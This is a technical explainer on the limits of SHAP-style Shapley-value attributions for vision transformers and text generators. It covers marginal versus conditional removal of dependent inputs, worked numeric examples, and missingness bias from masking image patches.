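# Limits of SHAP-style explanations for vision transformers and text-generation models with strongly dependent inputs

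## Shapley values and explaining a prediction by removing inputs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input a number, which is positive if that part raised the output and negative if it lowered the output. The numbers add up to the difference between the output and a reference value. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), building on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

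SHAP is one of many methods that explain a prediction by comparing a model's outputs with and without parts of the input. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, call these methods removal-based explanations. They counted 26 and found that each is defined by three independent choices: how to remove a part, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the comparisons as one score per part, which is the only choice that Shapley's rule determines.

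An input unit is the part of the input that receives a score, which may be an image region, a word or a whole sentence.

### The Shapley formula

A coalition $S$ is any subset of the set $N$ of $n$ input units, and a value function $v$ assigns each coalition a number, $v(S)$. In game theory, $v(S)$ is what the members of $S$ could earn by themselves. For a model, it is the output when only the units in $S$ are present.

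An obvious way to divide the total is to credit each unit with whatever it adds when it joins. The trouble is that this depends on which units joined before it. Shapley's solution is to average over every possible order of joining, which gives unit $i$ the score

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds to coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Those members can arrive in $|S|!$ orders, and the units after $i$ can arrive in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, write the formula out for three players. The weight is 1/3 when $i$ joins first, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions containing one other player, and 1/3 when $i$ joins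 last. Each coalition size therefore carries the same total weight.

Here is a case with two units. Suppose a film review consists of the words "not bad", and a classifier outputs the probability that the review is positive. With both words removed it outputs 0.5. With "not" alone it outputs 0.4, with "bad" alone 0.1, and with both words 0.7. (The numbers are invented.) There are two orders:

| Order of adding | "not" adds | "bad" adds |
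| --- | --- | --- |
| "not", then "bad" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Average | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The two scores sum to 0.2, which is the output on the full review minus the output with everything removed. This property, called efficiency or, in some papers, completeness, holds for every value function, as do three others. Symmetry means that two units which add the same amount to every coalition get the same score. A null player, meaning a unit that never changes the value of any coalition, gets zero. Linearity means that if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

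No other rule has all four properties for every value function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches the short proof. It begins with a game that pays 1 if every member of some set $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Units outside $T$ are null players, so they get nothing. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency require them to split the payoff equally. Any value function that is zero when no units are present is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its scores.

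The same decomposition explains the Shapley values in the film review. Relative to the starting value of 0.5, "not" alone contributes −0.1, "bad" alone contributes −0.4, and having both words present adds a further 0.7. This last term is an interaction, an effect of several units together beyond the sum of their separate effects. Each word's Shapley value includes half of it, or 0.35. The value for "bad" is therefore close to zero even though the classifier responds strongly to the word, because 0.35 nearly cancels its separate effect of −0.4.

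All of this mathematics applies after someone has chosen the value function $v$, and the four properties hold whether $v$ is sensible or absurd.

### From a prediction to a game

SHAP treats a prediction as a game in which the input units are the players and the model's output is the payoff. For a given input, $v(S)$ is the output, such as the probability of the class "dog", when the model has only the units in $S$. Most models cannot accept an input with missing units, so Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the values of the units kept. This definition calls for filling in the missing units with values that are likely given those kept (conditional removal), but in practice they mostly approximate it by filling them in without regard to the units kept (marginal removal).

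They also proved their own uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that sum one term per unit, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the sum matches the output, absent units get zero, and a unit's score never falls when the model changes so that the unit contributes at least as much to every coalition. This result is a large part of SHAP's appeal. But the Shapley values are unique only for a given value function, and Sarpong and Commey point out that the theorem doesn't specify which value function to use.

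The immediate practical problem is the number of model evaluations. Each unit is either included or removed, so $n$ units form $2^n$ coalitions, and the exact formula needs the model's output on each one. Ten units need 1,024 evaluations, twenty need about a million, and an image divided into 196 units would need about $10^{59}$.

KernelSHAP, from the same 2017 paper, gets around this with a fact about regression. Suppose one fits a purely additive approximation, $v(S) \approx \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$, to all $2^n$ coalitions by least squares, and gives the squared error on coalition $S$ the weight

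$$k(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

The fitted coefficients are then exactly the Shapley values. With four units, each coalition of one or three units has weight 1/4 and each coalition of two has weight 1/8, so the fit gives more weight to coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must match the model's outputs for those two exactly.

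The regression still has $2^n$ rows, so it saves computation only when fitted to a sample of them. As Aas and colleagues restate the procedure, KernelSHAP draws coalitions at random according to the kernel weights, runs the model on each, adds the empty and full coalitions, and solves the much smaller regression. The sampled rows have equal weight in this regression because the kernel weights already determined how likely each coalition was to be drawn.

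The model itself may not be additive, so the best additive fit under these weights can be poor even though its coefficients are the exact Shapley values. On "not bad", that fit predicts 0.75 for "not" alone, where the classifier's output was 0.4, and 0.45 for "bad" alone, where it was 0.1.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP's estimates converge to the true values as the sample approaches the full set of coalitions, but samples for large inputs fall far short of the full set. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 samples to converge for the image models they studied. They instead trained a second network that outputs approximate scores for all units in a single pass.

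Other work tries to get more out of each sample, commonly by evaluating every sampled coalition together with its complement, the units it leaves out. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves that KernelSHAP with this pairing produces exactly the same scores as fitting a second-degree polynomial with terms for pairs of units, which explains why pairing works so well. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) also uses the outputs seen so far to choose each new pair of coalitions. For the same total computing time, this method had a lower error on average than the best fixed sampling schemes, provided that one model evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough.

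These estimators improve how Shapley values are computed, but they all take the value function as given. Using more samples brings the estimate closer to the Shapley values for that function, but doesn't help determine whether the function was the right choice.

LIME, an older method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also fits a weighted linear model to outputs on partial inputs, with some words removed or some image regions greyed out. It gives less weight to partial inputs that are further from the original, and it keeps only a limited number of words or regions in the explanation. Lundberg and Lee showed that with these choices the fit does not in general recover the Shapley values.

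Leave-one-out is simpler still. It removes each unit by itself from the full input and records how much the output drops, which takes $n+1$ evaluations. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) did this with the words of film reviews and found that removing some words improved the prediction, such as "bonehead" in a review praising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". On "not bad", leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 0.6 and "bad" a score of 0.3. These total 0.9, although removing both words changes the output by only 0.2.

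The same four outputs give "bad" a clearly positive score under leave-one-out and a slightly negative one under Shapley's rule. Both calculations are correct. Leave-one-out measures what the word adds when "not" is present, and the Shapley score averages that with what it adds when "not" is absent.

### Patches, tokens and attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural-network design, to translate text. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds numbers that encode the token's position in the sequence. A stack of layers then updates these vectors step by step.

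Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. At each position, a layer computes three vectors from the current one: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the layer multiplies that position's query with the key of every position it may draw on, which gives one raw score per position. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the result is the average of the value vectors under those weights. Each layer runs several such operations in parallel (eight in the original design) and passes the result through a small further network. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) note in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* that the attention weights do not directly determine the output. Many later steps also shape it, so the weights alone do not explain a prediction.

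A text-generation model uses this machinery to predict one token at a time. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A procedure outside the network picks one, often at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The attention layers mask later positions, so each prediction depends only on earlier tokens. If the output to be explained is the probability of a particular next token, the natural input units are the tokens before it. An answer of several hundred tokens requires several hundred such predictions, each depending on the tokens generated before it.

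A vision transformer applies the same design to images. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches, convert each patch into a vector, and feed the sequence to a transformer as if the patches were words. An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches of $P \times P$ pixels gives $HW/P^2$ patches. The common sizes of 224 × 224 and 16 × 16 give a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Unlike in a text generator, every patch can draw on every other patch. An extra vector at the start of the sequence gathers information from all the patches, and the final layer uses that vector to classify the image.

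The position numbers carry no information about the two-dimensional layout when training starts, so the network has to learn from examples which patches are neighbours and how they relate. A patch of fur usually borders another patch of fur, and the words in a sentence depend on one another at least as strongly.

### What the formula leaves unspecified

Computing $v(S)$ for either kind of model requires choosing what the network receives in place of the missing units. Covert and colleagues' 2020 catalogue of options includes zeros, a uniform grey, a blur, values from other examples, samples from a generative model, and a separate model trained for each coalition.

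Transformers allow additional ways to remove an input. In the vision-transformer study, Covert and colleagues withheld patches by setting their raw attention scores to a large negative number, so that the softmax gives them practically no weight. The remaining weights still sum to one. If three patches had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4 wherever their raw scores stay the same. In text, one can delete a word, which shifts every later word's position, or replace it with a special mask token or another word.

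Each of these is a different value function with its own Shapley values. A model that multiplies two numbers, which Sarpong and Commey use as a running example, shows how much the choice of value function can change the scores. At the input (1, 1), the model's output is 1. Here, removing a number means replacing it with a fixed value, called a baseline. If the baseline is (0, 0), removing either number reduces the output to 0, as does removing both, so each gets a score of 1/2. If the baseline is (1, 0), removing the first number changes nothing, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. The model and the input are the same in both cases, and both pairs of scores satisfy efficiency, symmetry, the null-player property and linearity.

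## What a missing input means when inputs depend on each other

SHAP averages over many values for the removed units instead of using a single fixed baseline. These values are drawn either to fit the units kept (conditional removal) or without regard to them (marginal removal). The two methods give the same scores if the inputs are independent. Image patches and words are strongly dependent, so the scores can differ enough to credit different parts of the input.

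### Two ways to fill a gap

Let $x$ be the input whose prediction needs explaining, $x_S$ the values of the units in coalition $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ the remaining units, treated as random. Marginal removal uses the value function

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

and conditional removal uses

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

To compute the marginal version, one takes a training example, overwrites the units in $S$ with their values from $x$, runs the model, and averages the outputs over many examples. In each run, the values for the removed units all come from one real example, so they fit together, but they may not fit the units kept. If $S$ contains the patches showing a dog's head, marginal removal pastes that head into photographs of kitchens and ships. Conditional removal would average only over pictures in which that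 head could really appear, and nearly all of those also contain the rest of a dog.

Sarpong and Commey describe marginal removal as suited to asking how the prediction changes when someone sets an input to a certain value, and conditional removal as suited to asking how the expected prediction changes when someone learns that value.

### An input the model ignores

Take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores its second input. Each input follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and their correlation is 0.9. The prediction to explain is the output at (1, 1), which is 1.

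Under marginal removal, keeping $x_1$ gives a value of 1 and keeping only $x_2$ gives 0, the average of $x_1$ over the whole population. The scores are (1, 0).

Under conditional removal, keeping only $x_2 = 1$ gives 0.9, because that is the average of $x_1$ among cases where $x_2$ is 1. The other three values stay the same. The first input adds 1 when it joins first and 0.1 when it joins second, so its score is 0.55. The second input, which the model never uses, adds 0.9 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, so its score is 0.45, nearly half of the total credit.

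*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that in any linear model, an input's marginal score depends only on its own coefficient, while its conditional score also depends on the expected values of other inputs. An input with a coefficient of zero can therefore still get a nonzero conditional score.

Giving $x_2$ nonzero credit is consistent with the null-player property, which gives zero to a unit that never changes the value of any coalition. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains that the property applies to the game rather than the model. Although the model ignores $x_2$, adding it changes the value of a coalition in the conditional game from 0 to 0.9.

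### Two models that agree on every possible input

The second example has two binary inputs that are always equal, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occurring half the time. Janzing and colleagues use it with the model $f = x_1$. Now add a model $g$ that equals $x_1$ everywhere except at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, where it outputs 11 instead of 1. That combination never occurs, so no test on real data could tell $f$ and $g$ apart. At (1, 1) both output 1, and the coalitions have these values:

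| Inputs kept | Marginal, $f$ | Marginal, $g$ | Conditional, $f$ and $g$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores at (1, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (3, −2.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The 6 in the marginal column for $g$ is the average of 11 and 1, because keeping $x_1 = 1$ and drawing $x_2$ independently produces the impossible input half the time. This one entry changes the scores from (0.5, 0) to (3, −2.5). Both pairs add up to 0.5, as efficiency requires.

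The conditional scores are the same for $f$, $g$ and a third model, $h = x_2$, which uses only the other input. The marginal scores for $h$ are (0, 0.5). Nothing in the training data favours $f$ over $h$, so chance may decide which of them training produces. This is one way that retraining a model can flip the ranking of its inputs.

### The case for marginal removal

Janzing and colleagues start from the view that a model is a technical system whose inputs cause its output. To measure what a cause does, one sets it to a value and leaves everything else alone. Merely observing that $x_1$ is 1 also changes what one should expect of $x_2$, so a difference in output after the observation may be due to either input. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where $do$ marks a value that someone sets instead of observing, the quantity they want is

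$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

which is marginal removal.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a real property, such as a person's height, from the number entered into a program. Height and weight depend on each other in people, but one can enter any height alongside any weight. This is their answer to the objection that nobody can change a person's height without also changing their weight. Because their argument concerns only the numbers entered, it doesn't require knowing what causes what in the world.

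It follows that an input the function ignores must get a score of zero, which marginal removal guarantees. It also follows that Lundberg and Lee should have defined the scores with the marginal expectation, which they used only as a shortcut, instead of the conditional expectation. On this view, researchers who replace the shortcut with a better estimate of the conditional expectation make the scores worse.

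Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, had already objected to giving scores to inputs the model does not use. They also found that results vary greatly with how the game is defined, and concluded that the uniqueness theorem is no reason to prefer any one definition.

Marginal scores are most clearly useful in debugging, where they can identify which of two closely correlated inputs a model uses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a model that might depend on body-mass index or on weight.

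All of this works well for $f$, but $g$ is a problem because its score of 3 for $x_1$ comes from an output at an input that can't occur. A defender of Janzing's argument could reply that the 11 is part of $g$, so an accurate description of the function should include it. I find that convincing for a short formula that somebody wrote down. In a neural network, though, nobody chose the outputs at impossible inputs, and training did nothing to constrain them.

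In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue against the marginal approach. A network may behave erratically on spliced inputs, so running it on them is not a controlled test of which inputs it uses. Its behaviour on impossible inputs can also make explanations misleading about sensitive attributes such as gender or race.

### The case for conditional removal

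The opposing argument, from Aas and colleagues, starts from the premise that a coalition's value should be the best guess at the model's output for someone who knows only the inputs in $S$. If guesses are judged by squared error, the best guess is the conditional expectation. *shapr* (2025), which describes the software that grew out of their work, adds that a model's output on implausible combinations of inputs has little practical relevance.

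Frye and colleagues require that formulas get the same explanation if they give identical outputs everywhere on the data manifold, the set of inputs that can occur. Many different formulas can agree in this way, as $f$, $g$ and $h$ do, and the differences between them have no consequences if the model will only ever receive inputs from that set. Conditional removal guarantees identical explanations because it runs the model only on those inputs.

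They tested marginal and conditional removal on a problem with a known answer, using 10,000 generated points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value, which made these points outliers. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest scores to the first five features. With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two thirds failed at the highest. Conditional removal had a far lower error rate.

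The errors came from splicing together values from different points. If a coalition keeps some normal features with values near 1 and fills in the rest from a point near 0, the mixture looks like an outlier, and the detector flags it before any of the five odd features has been added. The marginal-removal scores arguably record how the detector really responds, but they give the wrong features to somebody who wants to know what is odd about the point. The test favoured conditional removal in one respect, because the researchers had generated the data and knew the conditional distributions exactly.

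A drawback of conditional removal is that its scores partly describe the data. Frye and colleagues show that if a classifier's probabilities are exactly right, the conditional value of a coalition is the true probability of the class given the inputs in $S$, which doesn't depend on the model. They tested this on a survey with ten yes-or-no answers about drug use, which were used to predict whether people had taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added on average. The results agreed with the conditional scores, averaged over the data, of one fixed model that used all ten answers.

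So a conditional score can measure what an input is worth as evidence but reveal little about whether the model uses it. The problem grows with the number of dependent inputs. Suppose 196 binary inputs are always equal and the model outputs the first. When all of them are 1, any one of them is enough to predict the output, so each gets a score of 0.5/196, or about 0.0026. Marginal removal gives 0.5 to the first and zero to the other 195. In an image, a patch of fur surrounded by fur is nearly, though not exactly, a copy of its neighbors.

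### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the application. In their credit risk example, a loan applicant who wants to know which changes would improve the model's decision needs marginal scores. In their biology example, conditional scores are better suited to finding genes connected with a disease, because the model is only a tool for learning about the data.

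Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, describe two cases where the same formula needs different attributions. In both, the model outputs $x_1$, and $x_2$ is correlated with it. In a court, $x_1$ is whether a convict has reoffended before and $x_2$ is race. The convict is entitled to learn that the formula doesn't use race, so $x_2$ should get zero credit. In a hospital, $x_1$ is a high heart rate and $x_2$ is obesity. They think obesity should get some of the credit for a predicted heart attack, because losing weight could lower the heart rate.

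Correlation isn't enough in the hospital case, though. If some third condition caused both obesity and a high heart rate, the conditional scores could be the same and losing weight might do nothing. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) deals with this by intervening on the real quantities instead of the numbers typed into the program, so that setting one quantity also changes whatever it causes. This requires a diagram of what causes what. It's hard to see what such a diagram would look like for the patches of a photograph, where two neighbouring patches of fur are alike because they show the same dog, not because one causes the other.

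### Compromises

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a value function called ManifoldShap. Two of its three inventors also wrote the 2019 argument for marginal removal. It fills in the removed inputs as marginal removal does, but discards every result that falls outside a chosen region $Z$ of realistic inputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in Z\big].$$

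The region $Z$ might contain all inputs whose probability density exceeds some threshold. In practice, one trains a classifier to recognise inputs in the region. Changes to the model outside $Z$ then do not affect the scores, and one does not need to estimate a conditional distribution for each coalition.

In the example with two equal inputs, $Z$ contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), and ManifoldShap gives (0.25, 0.25) for both $f$ and $g$. It has removed the effect of the 11, but it also credits the input that $f$ ignores. With less extreme dependence the compromise works better. Taufiq and colleagues tested it on $f = x_1$ with two normal inputs correlated at 0.85, and on an altered model that differed from $f$ only outside a region meant to hold 99.9% of the data. They counted how often the unused input got the larger score, over 500 points:

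| Value function | Original model | Altered model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | never | more than 50% |
| Conditional | more than 30% | more than ManifoldShap |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

The test counts any credit to $x_2$ as a mistake, so it assumes the marginal definition of a correct score. Aas and colleagues made the opposite assumption in their experiments by measuring error as the distance from the exact conditional scores. KernelSHAP with marginal removal had a larger error than all their alternatives once the correlation in a three-input linear model exceeded 0.05. This result shows that their estimators work, but it can't show that conditional scores are the right target.

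ManifoldShap scores have no fixed meaning because they depend on a density threshold that the user has to pick. A lower threshold enlarges the region and moves the scores towards the marginal ones, which makes them more sensitive to unrealistic inputs. A higher threshold protects against those inputs but discards more of the evidence about what the function uses.

One can instead avoid the hard boundary by multiplying the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unlikely inputs count for little. Taufiq and colleagues show that this can fail, using the model $\exp(x_1^2/2)$ with two independent standard normal inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model exactly. The product depends only on $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets a score of zero although it is the only input the model uses.

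Michiels and colleagues keep the conditional score and split it in two. When unit $i$ joins coalition $S$, write $R$ for the units still missing. The model part is the effect of setting $x_i$ while the units in $R$ keep the distribution they had before anyone knew $x_i$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid x_S\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid x_S\big].$$

The dependence part is the further change when the distribution of $R$ is updated to take account of $x_i$:

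$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid x_S, x_i\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid x_S\big].$$

Averaging each part over all orders gives two numbers per input. In the example with correlation 0.9, the score of 0.55 for $x_1$ comes entirely from the model part, and the score of 0.45 for $x_2$ comes entirely from the dependence part. A reader can see that the model doesn't use $x_2$. An unused input always has a model part of zero, so the convict and the patient could both use the same explanation.

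The model part differs from the marginal score, which was 1 for $x_1$. When $x_2$ joins first, it has already raised the expected value of $x_1$ to 0.9, so setting $x_1$ to 1 adds only 0.1. The split also reintroduces impossible inputs. For $g$, computing the model part involves running $g$ at (1, 0), so the conditional score of 0.25 for $x_1$ splits into a model part of 2.75 and a dependence part of −2.5. The method still requires the conditional distributions.

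If some of the dependence follows a known rule, *RelShap* (2026) uses only that rule. Its worked example is a linear model in which $x_2$ can be calculated from $x_1$ but not the other way round. Keeping $x_1$ therefore fixes $x_2$ too, while keeping $x_2$ leaves $x_1$ to vary as in marginal removal. This moves half of the credit for $x_2$ to $x_1$. The method suits a table in which one column is computed from another, but no formula gives one patch of a photograph from its neighbour.

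### Why conditional distributions are hard to estimate

Conditional removal requires a distribution for the missing units given the units kept, for every coalition that the calculation uses. The drug survey had only ten yes-or-no answers, so Frye and colleagues could easily look up other people who had given the same answers. But for most coalitions of image patches, no other image in the training data matches the patches kept.

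Without exact matches, one has to assume a form for the data's distribution or learn it. Aas and colleagues tried assuming normal distributions, and also tried weighting training examples by how closely they resembled the input on the units kept. The second method worked well when it had to match only a few units, and their combined method used it for three at most. With more units to match, even the nearest examples are far away. Work on tabular data continues. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries networks pre-trained for tabular prediction. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that earlier work on conditional scores gave almost entirely point estimates, so users couldn't tell how far off the scores might be.

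For larger inputs, Frye and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network. One learned to generate the missing inputs. The other, called a surrogate, learned to predict the original model's output directly from partial inputs. On images of handwritten digits, the mean squared error in predicting the model's output from a partial image was 0.0448 for marginal removal, 0.0257 for the generator and 0.0121 for the surrogate. Even perfect conditional removal would leave some error, since part of an image doesn't determine the output. On the drug survey, they could calculate this minimum error, which was 0.0436, and the surrogate came close with 0.0441. The minimum for the digits is unknown, so we can't tell how much of the surrogate's 0.0121 error is avoidable. Each model also needs its own surrogate, which Taufiq and colleagues consider harder to train than the original model.

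Modern image generators produce far more realistic fillings, but a realistic filling needn't come from the right conditional distribution. Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise from it step by step. A common way to fill a gap with one is to overwrite the known part at every step with a noisy copy of the real pixels and let the model generate the rest. *Generating Graphs for a Reason* (2026) explains that the noise added to the known part doesn't depend on what the model has generated so far. The two parts can be mismatched at their boundary, and the fillings only approximate samples from the conditional distribution. A more powerful model doesn't remove this error.

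In text, a language model gives the probability of the next token based on the tokens before it, but a gap in the middle of a sentence must also fit the words after it. The probability of a filling is proportional to its probability given the earlier words, multiplied by the probability of the later words given that filling. Converting these products to exact probabilities requires summing them over every possible filling. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a gap of three tokens has $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ fillings, and a coalition may leave dozens of gaps. Sampling fillings avoids this sum, but it makes the scores for one model depend on the quality of another model's text. Fixed baselines such as black pixels or a mask token avoid this computation, but like marginal removal, they ignore the units kept.

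## Removing patches from an image

A popular way to remove a patch from an image is to paint it black. The surrounding patches often carry much of the same information, so the model may not need the missing one. A photograph with black squares also looks unlike the images the model was trained on.

### How the grid divides the credit

Suppose a dog covers $m$ patches of a photograph and the classifier can recognise it from any one of them. A coalition has the value 1 if it contains at least one of these patches and 0 otherwise. In any order of joining, only the first dog patch adds anything. Each dog patch comes before the others in $1/m$ of the orders, so each scores $1/m$. If the dog covers four patches, each scores 0.25. With patches half as wide, the dog covers 16, and if any one of them is still enough, each scores 0.0625. The dog's scores add up to 1 on both grids, but it looks fainter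 on the finer map.

Splitting credit among redundant patches can make a large object seem less important than a small one. Suppose a dog covers 16 patches, any one of which is enough to raise the output by 0.6, and a ball that fills a single patch raises the output by another 0.1. Each dog patch gets 0.0375 and the ball gets 0.1, so the ball ranks first. Adding up the dog's patches corrects the order, but this requires knowing which patches to add.

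If a classifier needs all $m$ patches to recognise the dog, each patch also gets a Shapley value of $1/m$, by symmetry and efficiency. Two very different models therefore produce the same map. Leave-one-out distinguishes them, because removing one patch reduces the second model's output to zero but leaves the first model's output unchanged. However, this means that leave-one-out gives every part of the dog a score of zero for the first model.

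*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model relies on the background by removing one of 196 patches at a time. It divides the average effect of the patches outside the object's bounding box by the average effect of those inside, and treats a ratio above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation. If a large object has many interchangeable patches, removing any one of them would have little effect, which would lower the average inside the box and could raise the ratio even if the model relies on the object.

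A region's total attribution is independent of the grid only if the region doesn't interact with the rest of the image. For example, suppose a classifier for "dog on a lead" outputs 1 if the lead, which fills one patch, and at least one patch of the dog are present, and 0 otherwise. If the whole dog is one input unit, the dog and the lead get 1/2 each. If the dog consists of $m$ interchangeable patches, adding the lead changes the output from 0 to 1 unless it is added before all of them, so the lead gets $m/(m+1)$ and the dog's patches share $1/(m+1)$. With 16 dog patches, the lead gets 0.94 and the entire dog 0.06.

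### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the problem caused by the strange appearance of masked images. Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by how inputs are removed, rather than by the information lost.

One experiment blacked out 16 × 16 patches in 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The main model was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and so needs a complete rectangle of pixels. As more patches were blacked out, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as crossword puzzle, maze and carton. For example, the model classified a photograph of a flatworm with scattered black squares as a crossword puzzle.

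The drift occurred whether Jain and colleagues removed the most salient patches first, the least salient first, or patches at random. They also checked how closely each new prediction was related to the original in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. With a quarter of the image masked, ResNet-50's predictions were already largely irrelevant to the picture. Filling the patches with the average colour or random colours gave similar results. Blurring them caused less bias, but it doesn't remove all the information, since people can still roughly recognise many fully blurred photographs.

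To see what this does to explanations, they ran LIME with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. They then compared the top-scoring patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, these patches overlapped hardly more than random sets would.

They then blacked out the top-scoring patches and counted how often the prediction changed. If an explanation identifies the patches a model uses, removing them should change the model's prediction sooner than removing others. They tried four rankings on ResNet-50: its own, one from a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, one from a vision transformer, and a random one. All four changed the predictions at about the same rate, because the black squares themselves had more effect than the choice of patches. After they retrained the network on images with half the patches blacked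 out, its own ranking did best.

### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

A vision transformer can accept fewer vectors than usual, so Jain and colleagues dropped the vectors of the removed patches. They did this after the network had added the positional encodings, which preserved the information about each remaining patch's position.

With this method, a small vision transformer about the size of ResNet-50 kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing. When the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one, and the predictions were not concentrated in a few classes. In the test with four rankings, removing patches according to the transformer's own ranking changed its predictions fastest, followed by the ranking from a second training run. The ResNet-50 and random rankings had little effect. Retraining on partial images made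 little difference, so Jain and colleagues concluded that vision transformers don't need it.

Dropping patches accounts for only part of the improvement. With patches blacked out instead, the same transformer already showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping them reduced the bias further. When patches were dropped, the transformer's LIME explanations agreed perfectly across the eight colours, but this was guaranteed because dropping a patch involves no colour.

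Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, report less encouraging results for vision transformers. They fine-tuned (further trained) an existing vision transformer to recognise tumours in brain scans. In one example, it correctly predicted "tumor" on the full scan but switched to "healthy" when black squares covered irrelevant patches, although the tumour was still visible. The shift towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be.

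They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean images:

$$\text{bias}(f) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

$p_c$ is the share of clean images that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the same share for masked images. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the shares are identical. If a model labels half of the clean scans "healthy" and half "tumor", but labels 74% of the masked scans "healthy", the bias is $0.74 \ln 1.48 + 0.26 \ln 0.52 \approx 0.12$.

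The measure can miss errors that cancel out, for instance if masking changes as many predictions from healthy to tumour as from tumour to healthy. It can also count lost information as bias. With every patch removed, all images look the same, so any deterministic model assigns them to one class. If there are four equally common classes, the measure is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, even for a model that handles missing patches perfectly.

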